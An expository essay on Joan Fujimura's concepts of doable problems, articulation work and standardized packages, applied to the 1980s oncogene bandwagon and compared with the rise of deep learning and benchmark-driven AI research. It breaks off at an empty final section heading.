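# Doable Problems and Scientific Bandwagons: Joan Fujimura's Sociology of Science and Its Application to Deep Learning

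## What makes a research problem doable: Fujimura's account of 1987

Sociologists of science have repeatedly asked why scientists often work on one question while leaving aside another that they think is more important. In the 1980s the American sociologist Joan Fujimura studied this puzzle among cancer researchers and concluded that scientists look for *doable* problems. A problem is doable when its tasks fit together at the levels of the experiment, the laboratory and the social world. A social world is a group with shared activities and commitments, such as a discipline, a funding agency or an industry, whose support the research needs. Fujimura set this out in "Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research" (1987), and a year later she used it to explain scientific bandwagons, in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organizations commit their resources to one approach. Other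 scholars have since applied her terms to computer science, including Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, who interviewed researchers working on fair AI for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024).

Fujimura is now professor emerita of sociology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) awarded her its Bernal Prize, and *Bernal Prize 2023* (4S, 2023) credits her with tools for linking scientists' daily decisions to trends across whole institutions and fields. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, she joined a study group with Susan Leigh Star and Adele Clarke, whose adviser in San Francisco was the sociologist Anselm Strauss. The members were medical sociologists who taught themselves the sociology of science because there were no courses in it, according to *Imagining Alternative and Better Worlds* (Fletcher and Clarke,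 2018), an interview with Clarke.

Strauss had studied how hospital staff organize the care of patients. Howard Becker, another influence on the group, had described works of art as the product of many people cooperating through shared conventions. Fujimura and her colleagues studied laboratories in the same way. Star wrote of treating science as just "something that people do together", and Fujimura started from the premise that science is work. Explaining why a scientist picked a problem then means asking ordinary questions about a workplace: who has the skills, who pays, what equipment is already available, and who will want the result.

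### What each level demands

Fujimura's fieldwork ran through 1986. She observed academic and industrial cancer laboratories, took part in tumor biology courses, and interviewed scientists, technicians, students, funding administrators and the managers of a biotechnology company (*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, 1988).

An experiment is a set of tasks at the bench, and it needs a technique that can answer the question. One of Fujimura's examples is separating DNA fragments by size. With a centrifuge, a molecular biologist needed "golden hands" to do this, and few people tried. Electrophoresis sorts the fragments by drawing them through a gel with an electric current. Once suppliers began to sell equipment and procedures for it, experiments of this kind flourished, although the questions had been just as interesting before.

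A laboratory runs many experiments at once, and it has already spent money on particular people, instruments and lines of research. A new problem must either suit these or justify changing them. Such changes are expensive because the head of the laboratory has to train or hire people and buy equipment, while the budget changes only in small steps. Applying for grants to get more money also takes time away from research.

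The social world is harder to define. *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'* (Möllers, 2017) describes social worlds as groups that share commitments to common activities, along with resources and ideas about how to do the work. They lack clear boundaries and often contain conflict. The social worlds that can withhold support from a cancer laboratory include the discipline that judges its papers, the agency that funds it, the companies that supply its materials and sometimes an employer that wants a product.

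In her 1988 paper, Fujimura writes that the promoters of research on cancer genes posed questions for other scientists that met three conditions. Scientists could investigate the questions by experiment with the new DNA methods, laboratories already had the resources or could import them fairly easily, and the answers would satisfy significant audiences. She does not mention levels here, but each condition corresponds to one of them. A problem has to meet all three conditions to be doable. In their restatement of the 1987 account, Fahimi and colleagues stress that research that fits in the laboratory and at the bench is still not doable if the important actors in its social world will not support it.

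Tumor virology in the 1970s looks like an example of this, although Fujimura doesn't describe it in terms of levels. Virologists had working methods and heavy funding, and they had found viral genes that caused tumors in laboratory animals. But nobody had traced a naturally occurring tumor to those genes. Other scientists attacked the program that paid for most of the work, and in 1980 the leaders of the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, decided to break it up. Virologists could still run their experiments, but their sponsors had lost patience with the lack of useful results for human cancer.

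The case in the 1987 paper is research on oncogenic antibodies at a biotechnology company. A company is a useful place to study how scientists construct problems because they answer to more than one social world there. Molecular biologists in private firms still built their careers through publications, as Fujimura notes in the later paper, while the firms were investing in products with uncertain commercial returns. A project at such a firm has to produce papers that academic colleagues respect and also maintain the prospect of a product to sell. *Crafting Science*, Fujimura's 1996 book on cancer-gene research, devotes a chapter to the making of doable problems.

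### Articulation work

The levels seldom fit together on their own, so someone has to make them fit. Fujimura, following Strauss, calls this articulation work. Möllers quotes her 1987 definition, "pulling together everything that is needed to carry out production tasks", which covers activities such as planning, monitoring, adjusting and coordinating. Production tasks are the experiments and analyses themselves. When articulation work succeeds, Fujimura calls the result alignment of levels.

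Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, gives a clear example from hospitals, where nurses help prevent lung infections after surgery. The patient has to breathe deeply and cough, which is simple but painful, so the nurse must schedule it for a time when the pain is not at its peak. The nurse must also teach the patient before the operation, because patients are often too heavily medicated right afterward to take anything in. If the nurse forgets, the patient may resist. A respiratory therapist then comes in with a machine, and the therapist's visits must be timed around the pain medication. Nearly all of the effort goes into making the coughing possible. Laboratory research requires similar work, such as persuading a grant panel, finding bench space and trained staff, and getting the right cells to the right person when they are needed.

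Several conditions lighten the load. Spare resources give room for maneuver, since a group with money can split a project and pay a subcontractor for the tasks it does not want. A clear division of labor saves people from renegotiating who does what. It also helps if tasks are modular, so that one person can finish a piece and hand it back without stopping everyone else. Better still, the piece may come ready-made, as a kit, an instrument or a written recipe that works much the same in any laboratory. (Fujimura's standardized packages join such routine methods to a theory.)

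Money alone is not enough, however. Strauss cites a 1986 study in which Star followed a large, well-financed artificial intelligence program. Its leader let researchers define their own problems, but they had trouble fitting their results back into the main project because the coordinating work was tacit and spread over many people.

Uncertainty increases articulation work. A group cannot book staff, order materials or promise results for steps it cannot foresee, so it must keep replanning. Strauss observes that surgical teams doing a hip replacement can draw on thousands of earlier operations, and coordination seems automatic. When a patient's routine illness turns problematic, new drugs cause side effects, more specialists get involved, every change disrupts someone else's arrangements, and the case may end in what he and his colleagues call a "cumulative mess". Basic research is more like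 the second case. Fujimura describes its problem-solving as rarely standardized and its results as never assured.

Scientists who lack the resources to pass unwelcome tasks to others can adjust the research problem instead. Möllers studied a German group in this position, which had a government commission to develop software for "smart" video surveillance. The funder wanted solutions to security problems and required the researchers to turn their results into products or patents, while their disciplines wanted publishable science. In the grant proposal, the researchers translated the funder's practical concerns into scientific questions. Later, when a task pleased the funder but did nothing for their discipline, they took problems that interested them and recast these as something close enough to what the funder seemed to want. The more of this adjusting they had to do, the more troublesome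 they found the government's demands. Articulation work therefore affects the content of science, because the effort to fit a problem to such demands partly determines which question a group studies.

### A radiation laboratory takes up cancer genes

A short example in the 1988 paper has all the parts. A senior investigator had been studying how radiation transforms cells in culture, or turns them cancerous. Other researchers had proposed that cancer begins with proto-oncogenes, normal genes that can change into cancer-causing genes called oncogenes. The investigator sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA techniques, which are used to cut, join and copy pieces of DNA. The student was to help test two hypotheses. One was that radiation mutates proto-oncogenes or moves them to a different place in the DNA. The other was that radiation damage makes it easier for a viral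 oncogene to insert itself into the cell's DNA.

This case is easy to sort by level, although Fujimura does not do so herself. At the level of the experiment, the hypotheses give researchers particular genes to examine and a kind of change to look for, and the new techniques can detect such changes. The old methods could show that irradiated cells had become cancerous, but not what had happened in their DNA.

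The laboratory had cell cultures and experience with radiation, and lacked only someone who could work with genes. A student filled that gap by spending some months learning the techniques, which had by then become routine enough for a newcomer to pick up. The head of the laboratory therefore did not have to recruit a molecular biologist or drop the existing work.

In the social world, the project tied an older line of research to a theory that funders and journals were excited about, and it gave the student skills that universities and companies were competing to hire for. The articulation work consisted of finding a host laboratory, releasing the student to go there, and choosing hypotheses that used the old cells and the new methods together. Without a suitable laboratory nearby, the same two hypotheses would have been much less doable, though just as interesting.

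### Doable, easy, important, true

Fujimura reports no result for either hypothesis, but this does not affect her argument. The project would have been doable even if radiation turned out to have nothing to do with proto-oncogenes. Doability depends on whether people can carry out the research and interest others in it, not on whether the hypothesis is correct. In 1984, when many researchers were already taking up work on cancer genes, the journal *Science* still described the evidence that these genes caused human cancers as circumstantial, though accumulating rapidly.

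A doable problem can still be hard. Gregor Sutcliffe, a student of the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert, had never sequenced DNA when he took on a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. He needed seven months to work out about 1,000 bases, the units in which DNA carries its code, reading one strand and then the other as a check. He spent six more months sequencing the rest of the loop of DNA that held the gene, which completed his thesis. The work was long and tedious, but a student could plan it and finish it.

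The gap between doable and important problems bothered scientists themselves. A researcher in an oncogene laboratory described the work to Fujimura as a series of logical steps: identify a protein involved in turning cells cancerous, clone its gene, and sequence the gene. Money for sequencing was always available. "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information," the researcher said.

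This account risks being circular. The 1988 paper describes doable problems as "successful research projects", and if a problem counts as doable only once somebody has succeeded with it, then doability cannot explain the success. The checklist of technique, laboratory resources and audience avoids this problem, because an observer can apply it before the work begins. A harder issue is how much the accepted results depend on the world itself. Fujimura holds that scientists construct information through negotiation, and she writes that anyone who enters uncharted territory will probably find something interesting. She may be right, but some areas yield clean results sooner than others, and coordination could not have produced a sequence from a method that did not work.

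### Careers, grants and short horizons

Fujimura argues that scientists prefer doable problems, even when they can see more important ones, because they are building careers while they solve problems, and the two activities conflict. Problem-solving is slow and uncertain, but universities judge scientists by their publications and their students. Fujimura states that no scientist could any longer take five years to produce results and still expect to win grants. A tumor virologist told her that funders wanted progress within a "political time span". If one approach takes years longer than another to turn into a doable problem, most researchers choose the quicker and more certain one.

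The pressure is greatest for beginners. A senior investigator told Fujimura that a new assistant professor has many departmental chores and needs a grant. The grant requires preliminary data, so the project has to start with little money and produce results quickly. The newcomer therefore avoids the fundamental problems and adds one small piece to a "well-plowed field", which the investigator thought made the science "more superficial than it should be". A graduate student who had moved from cellular immunology to a cancer gene described a similar choice more cheerfully. The professor had said, "There's the funding, go for it," and the student reasoned that one could always change later. Fujimura concludes that, for many new researchers, the decision to work on cancer genes no longer depended on whether the work would yield cures.

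The senior investigator traced the problem to the way science is funded and young scientists are rewarded. Another respondent, who said that cancer-gene research was surging because it was doable and gave quick results, likewise blamed the supporters of research for the short horizons, not the researchers. That seems right as far as Fujimura's evidence goes, since a young scientist who ignored the timetable would have lost the grant. But the evidence is mostly testimony, and she does not compare the people who joined the field with others who stuck to slower problems. A good deal of it also has little to do with careers. Almost all her respondents spoke of intellectual excitement, and one, who came from protein biochemistry, valued the DNA methods because they opened up questions "which there is as yet no other way of approaching".

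## How oncogene research became a bandwagon, 1970s to 1996

In her 1988 paper, Fujimura asked why so many scientists turned to the same problem within a few years. The pressure to publish quickly cannot explain this, because it weighed on scientists in many fields. Besides doing fieldwork in laboratories, she read journal articles, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues, went to lectures and a cancer conference, and obtained grant figures from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She divides the story into seven stages: cancer research before the 1970s, the invention of recombinant DNA methods, their standardization, the oncogene theory, the marketing of theory and methods together, the decision of other groups to "buy" them, and a snowball effect. Her explanation centers on the "standardized package", her term for a theory joined to routine methods that many laboratories can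 adopt with little adjustment.

### From specialist techniques to mail order

Cancer is a name for more than a hundred diseases that share uncontrolled cell growth. Before the mid-1970s, each specialty studied it in its own way. Classical geneticists transplanted tumors between inbred mice, virologists infected cells with animal viruses, and others looked at the effects of hormones, chemicals or radiation. Molecular biologists, who study how DNA works inside the cell, did little of this research. They had worked mostly on bacteria and viruses and had no way to manipulate the DNA of humans and other eukaryotes, organisms whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus.

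In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from a eukaryote to DNA from a simpler organism. By 1977 they could also clone a eukaryotic gene by inserting it into bacterial DNA and letting the bacteria multiply until there were enough copies to analyze. They could sequence genes faster and transfer a gene into living cells to see what it did. But only specialists in these methods could use them efficiently.

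Fujimura defines standardized technologies as "tacit knowledge made explicit and routine". The inventors of a technique know things about it that they have never written down, and newcomers have to learn these from them or by trial and error. By about 1980, molecular biologists had turned much of this knowledge into written procedures, ready-made materials and machines. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading center of molecular biology, published a manual of cloning recipes in 1982, and many others were available two years later. The nonprofit American Type Culture Collection sent out DNA samples for the cost of maintenance and shipping. Companies such as New England Biolabs sold restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific points, so laboratories no longer had to purify their own.

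The first automated DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA to order, came out in 1981. By 1984 there were seven more reliable models on the market. Automated sequencing machines followed in 1986. Their operators needed to know little more than which chemicals to put in, whereas less than ten years earlier Gregor Sutcliffe had earned a doctorate for sequencing DNA.

All this lowered the cost of entry, because laboratories spent less on training, supervision, failed attempts and materials. They could therefore run more experiments on the same budget. Fujimura gives no prices, so we can't tell from her paper how large the saving was. But it mattered for laboratories outside Harvard, Stanford and the few other places that had developed the methods. These laboratories could now order by mail what they once had to learn in person.

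### A theory to go with the tools

The new methods worked on almost any gene, and the oncogene theory gave cancer researchers a reason to pick particular ones. Two groups arrived at the theory separately. Tumor virologists, who studied how certain viruses turn cells cancerous, concluded that normal cells contain genes that can be triggered to make them cancerous. Molecular biologists, among them Robert Weinberg, used gene transfer to study human tumors not caused by viruses. In 1983 Weinberg and his associates claimed that their cancer genes and the virologists' belonged to the same class.

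If the oncogene theory was right, researchers working on chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses had all been studying different ways of activating the same kind of gene. Fujimura calls this a "one-size-fits-all" explanation, and its promoters hinted at a common cure. No other coherent theory described how cancer begins at the molecular level.

The promoters then gave other scientists experiments to do and materials to do them with. In a 1983 review article, the virologist J. Michael Bishop summarized several other lines of cancer research and proposed experiments to link each of them to oncogenes. He had already suggested that families with an inherited tendency to cancer might carry the same genes that virologists had found. In 1984 oncogene researchers held their first annual meeting. They also gave away probes, pieces of DNA that pick out a matching gene from among thousands. One laboratory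 received so many requests that a technician worked full-time making and mailing probes, until the laboratory handed its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection. The promoters had chosen the genes for their suspected role in cancer, so a laboratory that ordered a probe already had a hypothesis and part of what it needed for an oncogene experiment.

Some of the persuasion had little to do with evidence. One respondent told Fujimura that a talk promoting oncogenes at a cell biology conference awed most of the audience, who could not judge the difficulties in the data.

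### What each group gained

The French sociologist Bruno Latour had argued that the easiest way to win supporters is to tailor a project to what they already want. Fujimura agrees but adds that different groups want different things, so tailoring the project to each group takes a great deal of negotiation. Promoters of the package avoided most of this negotiation because each group found its own use for the same theory and methods.

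Oncogene research gave tumor virologists a way to move into human cancer after the National Cancer Institute (NCI) broke up the program that had supported them. It gave molecular biologists access to a well-funded field, where the NCI's budget alone was $1.2 billion in 1984. It also helped the NCI's administrators defend their past spending. The virus program had cost almost $1 billion, but the institute's director, Vincent DeVita, argued that the knowledge it had produced would justify the entire national cancer budget since 1971.

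DeVita also got Congress's attention with oncogenes. He told Fujimura that nobody there understood molecular genetics, so he would point at a congressman and explain that they both had genes "responsible for causing cancer".

Students and new investigators gained better job prospects as well as quick projects and grants. One postdoctoral researcher was sure that working in both cancer research and molecular biology would lead to a job in a university or industry. Large drug companies, including Merck and Hoffmann-La Roche, also invested. A research director at Hoffmann-La Roche said that anyone interested in the resulting products "can't afford not to be in the race now". Stephen Turner founded Oncor to sell tests for diagnosing tumors, and admitted that he was gambling on a clinical use that nobody had yet shown. Meanwhile, he sold materials to basic researchers, and Fujimura saw a well-worn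 photocopy of an Oncor advertisement taped up beside a graduate student's bench.

Some of the money for the growth in oncogene research came from other lines of research. DeVita told *Nature* in 1983 that the NCI had cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years, on scientific grounds, and that the institute was unlikely to get a larger budget. The cuts began around 1977, before the oncogene theory had caught on, so the theory can account for only part of them. But without a larger budget, the NCI could expand oncogene research further only by cutting something else.

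### The growth in funding and the snowball effect

The grant figures that Fujimura obtained show how fast the field grew:

| NIH support | First year given | 1987 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncogene projects | 54 (1983) | 648 | 12-fold |
| Money for oncogene projects | $5.5 million (1983) | $103.2 million | about 19-fold |
| Money for genetic manipulation in cancer research | $16.3 million (1977) | $194.4 million | about 12-fold |

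Funding for oncogene research roughly doubled every year for four years, and the average project grew from about $102,000 to $159,000. But the NIH only created its oncogene category in 1983, and the figures come from a keyword search. Some of the later projects may have been older lines of work under a new label, especially since applicants had reason to use a word that funders liked. The figures for genetic manipulation start in 1977, so they don't depend on the new category, and they still show fast growth of about 28 percent a year. The totals also depended on who drew the categories. DeVita counted $198 million for molecular genetics at the NCI alone in 1984, more than the whole NIH listed under genetic manipulation in cancer research three years later.

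By 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were joining the bandwagon primarily because it was a bandwagon, which she calls the snowball effect. Each commitment made the next one easier or more rewarding. Laboratories with grants became customers for suppliers like Oncor, whose products made the work easier for other laboratories. Those laboratories needed trained staff, which gave students another reason to learn the methods. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the oldest and largest cancer center in the United States, also moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, Paul Marks, who replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists.

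The people Fujimura studied were themselves talking about an "oncogene bandwagon", so she did not impose the idea on them. Their motives are harder to establish, because interviews cannot easily show whether someone who joined in 1984 was following the crowd or was impressed by several years of new findings. The study also covers only one bandwagon, which succeeded. Without a comparison to an equally standardized package that failed to spread, it is difficult to say how much the packaging contributed to that success.

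### Packages, boundary objects and allies

Fujimura developed the idea of the package in a 1992 chapter of Pickering's collection *Science as Practice and Culture*. The chapter's subtitle, "Standardized Packages, Boundary Objects, and 'Translation'", includes her term and two others that sociologists were using to explain how scientists with different interests work together.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) introduced the term "boundary object" for a thing or idea that several groups share while each uses it in its own way. Star and Griesemer studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander, an heiress and amateur naturalist, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment affects the evolution of species, and he depended on amateur collectors, university administrators,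 patrons and hired field hands. These people were all interested in California's animals and their habitats, but for different reasons, and they never had to agree on a theory. "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation," Star and Griesemer write. The museum did need strict rules for collecting and describing specimens, so that Grinnell could use what other people brought in.

Star and Griesemer name two separate aids to cooperation, boundary objects and standard methods, and a standardized package combines them. "Cancer gene" could mean different things to a virologist, a radiation biologist and a congressman, much as an animal species could at the museum. But the virologist and the radiation biologist also ordered the same probes and followed the same manuals, which left them much less room to diverge. Boundary objects explain how groups can cooperate while continuing to disagree, whereas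 the package is meant to explain a stronger outcome, how agreement formed among many cancer researchers that cancer is a disease of DNA.

Latour and his colleague Michel Callon used the term "translation" for winning allies by recasting their concerns to fit one's own project. Star and Griesemer compare this to a funnel, because the story follows one scientist or manager through whom everybody else has to pass. In practice, several groups are trying to enlist one another at once. Fujimura's history has elements of both patterns. She concludes that molecular biologists "managed to impose their definition of the situation" on much of cancer research, which sounds like the funnel. But DeVita was also using oncogenes to win over Congress, and Turner to win customers.

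*Crafting Science* (1996) traces the history of standardized experimental systems in cancer research back to 1920 and ends with a general account of how scientific ideas change. According to a reviewer quoted by her publisher, Fujimura rejects both the view that information simply accumulates and the view that revolutions leave scientists unable to understand their predecessors. Scientific terms shift in meaning as interests and technology change, while the overall landscape may remain recognizable. Her account of packages also came to allow for more change. In 1988 she wrote that standardized technologies travel between settings with "little or no change", but in her later definition, tools, practices and theories "both change and are changed by their circulation".

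### Objections from other scholars

The *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* (1999), in the history of science journal *Isis*, calls the book "bloodless". The reviewer writes that the book leaves out the cancer patients whose blood and tumors were the raw material of the research, and that it deals with a moral issue, how some kinds of cancer research become priorities, without taking a moral perspective. The complaint about patients also applies to the 1988 paper, whose list of respondents includes no patients or practicing doctors. Fujimura reports that other research lost funding but doesn't ask whether patients were worse off as a result.

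In *Signs, Markers, Profiles, and Signatures*, a study of blood cancers, Keating and Cambrosio (2003) object that Fujimura retells the scientists' own story. In that story, a few elite biology laboratories invent something and it spreads as a finished product to lesser, clinical ones, so clinical work plays no part in the innovation. Their counterexample is an early method of screening human DNA for harmful genes, which came out of a clinical research project on sickle cell anemia in 1978.

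Keating and Cambrosio propose the term *biomedical platform* for an arrangement of instruments, materials and concepts that connects knowledge of normal biology with knowledge of disease. In the diagnosis of lymphoid tumors, for example, a pathologist looks at the cells under a microscope, antibody tests detect molecules on the cells' surfaces, and genetic tests look for altered DNA. Each newer platform joined the older ones without replacing them, and the microscope still came first. This is good evidence that cancer did not become just a disease of DNA for the people who diagnosed it. It is weaker evidence against Fujimura's account of why research laboratories changed direction, the main subject of the 1988 paper.

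In *Repertoires*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2016) proposed a rival concept. A repertoire is a well-aligned set of skills, behaviors, and material, social and intellectual components that groups use to do a certain kind of science. One of their examples is research on model organisms such as the fruit fly, where scientists shared data before publication, set up stock centers and databases, and knew how to win long-term government funding. The microbiome projects of the 2000s and 2010s spread in the same way, from the human gut to soil, homes and hospitals. Ankeny and Leonelli compare this spread to franchising because each new group adopts a proven way of organizing the whole enterprise. They also expect each group to vary it, as jazz musicians vary a standard.

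A repertoire doesn't need a new theory at its center, and it includes knowing how to raise money and manage people. Fujimura's package consists only of theory and methods, and funding is a reason to adopt it. Oncogene research would fit either description. The concept of a repertoire more naturally covers the meetings, free probes and sales pitch for Congress that promoters had along with their theory and toolkit. The concept of a package is easier to test, because an observer can check whether a field had a shared theory and routine methods before it grew. Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, argues that even the concept of a repertoire leaves out too much of society.

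### Was the theory right?

Fujimura gives four reasons for the package's success: it made doable problems easy to construct, its techniques were new and attractive, early work quickly produced novel information, and it suited the way laboratories and institutions were organized. She does not list the truth of the theory as a reason. She even writes in a footnote that the steps of a recombinant DNA experiment are "logical" only insofar as biologists agree to represent nature in that way.

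This organizational explanation is reasonable for the years up to 1984, because many people joined oncogene research before anyone could know whether oncogenes caused human cancer. It works less well over longer periods. Tumor virology was also well funded but produced few useful results for human cancer. Organization alone does not explain that failure, and it is unlikely to explain forty years of results from oncogene research.

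Researchers have linked mutations in hundreds of genes to cancer since the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cancer*. They have not found the single explanation that the bandwagon's promoters hoped for. Researchers on a US government project to catalogue the genetic features of each type of cancer found that mutations varied greatly between cancers and even within one tumor, and that two cancers of the same organ could differ more than two cancers of different organs.

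Treatments based on oncogene research have come slowly. In 1983 *Nature* ran an article called "The Rasmatazz of Cancer Genes", a pun on *ras*, a family of oncogenes. Drugs against the products of some other oncogenes came first, and the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, approved daraxonrasib, a pill that blocks RAS proteins, for advanced pancreatic cancer on August 26, 2026. Patients on the drug lived for a median of 13.2 months, against 6.7 months on chemotherapy (OncLive, *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, 2026). The drug nearly doubled median survival in a very deadly cancer, which is a real success for the theory, though far short of the "magic bullet" of the early 1980s.

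Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein have argued since about 2000 that the mutation theory reverses cause and effect. They think cancer starts when communication between cells breaks down and disturbs the structure of a tissue, and that mutations follow. With Sui Huang they restated their case in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (2025). According to a summary of the essay by the research institute ISB, many cancers have no identifiable driver mutation (one that pushes a cell toward cancer), and some healthy tissues carry such mutations without becoming cancerous. Frank (2025), an evolutionary biologist, takes these anomalies seriously but also sees much evidence for the genetic view, since certain mutations recur in tumors and are associated with faster cell division or with a failure of cells to die. The survival figures for daraxonrasib also suggest that at least some of these genes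 help sustain tumors, whatever started them.

In the last footnote of the 1988 paper, Fujimura writes that whether such packages matter as much in other bandwagons "is an empirical question". She suggests that other bandwagons might depend on different combinations, such as a problem and a method, or a method and a way of representing data. She calls for comparative studies of bandwagons within and across disciplines, and in different countries.

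## Deep learning and large language models compared with the oncogene bandwagon

Deep learning is an obvious case for the comparative studies that Fujimura called for. It is machine learning with many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how it came to dominate AI research. Citing Fujimura's 1992 chapter, they write that early AI failed to develop "doable problems". In their history, benchmarks filled this gap. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score used to rank competing AI methods.

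Koch and Peterson take little else from Fujimura and do not go through the stages of her bandwagon. Most of the history here comes from them, but the parallels with those stages do not.

### How benchmarks made AI problems doable

From the 1950s to the 1980s, leading AI researchers disagreed about what intelligence was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence came from many limited parts working together. They demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, such as puzzles and virtual building blocks, and the programs rarely coped with anything larger. The US defense research agency, DARPA, still gave a few elite groups two or three million dollars a year with little oversight. According to a history of the program quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers could not assess the work themselves and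 judged it partly by how nervous a speaker seemed. The researchers had no agreed way to show that a project had succeeded, and by the late 1980s much of the funding had gone.

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not seen before. The program that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

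Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded examples which words a sound most likely represents. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN won narrowly, and the next year it won by a wide margin against a larger field.

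A benchmark helps make a problem doable at all three of Fujimura's levels, though Koch and Peterson do not put it this way. The dataset and the score define the experiment. The laboratory needs computers and programmers, and can start from the last winner's methods. In the social world, the funder has already agreed on what counts as success. DARPA's staff also did much of the articulation work by dividing a vague ambition into attainable, measurable tasks.

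Building a benchmark also takes articulation work. In *Pixels and Weights*, an ethnography of computer vision laboratories, Engdahl (2025) followed a group of laboratories that were making a dataset of people's daily activities, filmed with head-mounted cameras. The laboratories had to agree on which activities to film, how to turn the film into data, how to label it and how to score the programs that used it. Engdahl cites Fujimura's *Crafting Science* among earlier laboratory studies and describes deep learning as "the right tool for the job", a phrase from Fujimura's work with Adele Clarke.

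During the 1990s, benchmarks spread from speech to other areas, including computer vision, and companies later began to sponsor contests. Eventually, researchers almost needed a top score to publish at the main conferences. Koch and Peterson argue that the safest career choice was then to make small improvements to the current best method. Fujimura's senior investigator had complained that young cancer researchers did much the same.

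### From neural networks to prompts

Before 2012, machine learning resembled cancer research before the 1970s, Fujimura's first stage, because several approaches existed side by side. Some researchers preferred decision trees, whose reasoning people can follow, and others preferred support vector machines, which came with mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were another option, which their supporters had revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, which works backward from a network's errors and adjusts its connections to reduce them. But training was slow, often failed, and took a lot of fiddling. This was like the second stage, when only specialists could use the new DNA methods efficiently.

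Two resources made training more practical. Andrew Ng and his students showed in the late 2000s that graphics processors, chips designed for video games and film effects, could greatly speed it up. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled pictures, then gave academic researchers far more examples than they had had before. Its makers paid online workers to label them.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. AlexNet's public score promoted neural networks to other researchers, as review articles and conference talks promoted oncogene research in Fujimura's marketing stage.

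Koch and Peterson measured what happened next by analyzing 90,000 papers that 14 leading AI conferences published between 1993 and 2018. They searched for keywords associated with five approaches and estimated when the rate of new papers on each changed. They also interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives from the field's early decades. Papers on deep learning surged from 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed flat and therefore shrank as a share of the fast-growing field.

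These counts show which methods accounted for the growth. The output of the other methods did not fall, so the counts do not show that researchers abandoned them. The counts also end before the rise of large language models. Like Fujimura's interviews, they cannot show whether researchers took up a method because others were using it or because of its results.

Companies quickly committed to deep learning. Google hired Ng and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a laboratory. These commitments made further ones easier, as in Fujimura's snowball stage. The companies published papers and gave away software and datasets, which kept academics working on questions that interested industry and trained students the companies could hire.

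Much of the standardization, Fujimura's third stage, came after the surge had begun. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) describes how a researcher can now get another team's code and data with a few clicks and rerun the experiment within minutes, which is faster than ordering enzymes by mail. Researchers also began to share pretrained models, which have already learned general patterns and need only some further training for a particular job. In 2013 a Google team showed that networks could learn useful patterns by predicting words in a large collection of text, without anyone labeling the data. Adapting a pretrained model still takes effort. The teams Engdahl observed had to collect and label new examples and adjust the models to their own cameras.

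In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that relates each word in a passage to all the others. Other researchers found that it also worked well on images. Fujimura described a theory as "one-size-fits-all", and the phrase also suits the transformer, although it is a method rather than a theory. In 2020 an OpenAI team published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves as model size, training data and computing power increase. These laws are deep learning's closest equivalent to her fourth stage, the theory.

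ChatGPT and similar products then let people use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, by typing a request, or prompt. Automated DNA sequencers had also reduced the need for expertise, but prompts reduced it much further, since the users now included millions of people outside science.

### Did scaling laws take the place of a theory?

Laboratories could use the oncogene theory to decide which genes to examine and how to interpret the results. Deep learning had no comparable theory in 2013. A 1989 theorem showed that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right parameters or guarantee that the network will handle new data well. Other theories of learning supported using simple models, but very large networks turned out to predict better than smaller ones.

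In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to compare deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied furiously that rejecting methods that work because nobody can yet explain them is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. He did not claim that a theory of deep learning existed.

Scaling laws served some of the purposes of a theory. They gave researchers a next step, training a larger model on more data, and gave investors a reason to expect a return. Engdahl calls them a hypothesis, "or perhaps an imperative". But scaling laws describe a regularity without explaining it, and unlike the oncogene theory, they do not identify a particular part as the cause. They also appeared seven years after the surge in papers, so they cannot have started it.

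The gap between theory and practice has not closed since. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, writes that the field is splitting between work aimed at benchmark scores and mathematical theory that often doesn't apply to modern systems. Fujimura allowed for other combinations, and the one that best fits deep learning is a problem joined to a method, where benchmarks are the problems and large neural networks are the method.

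### Cheap to use, expensive to build

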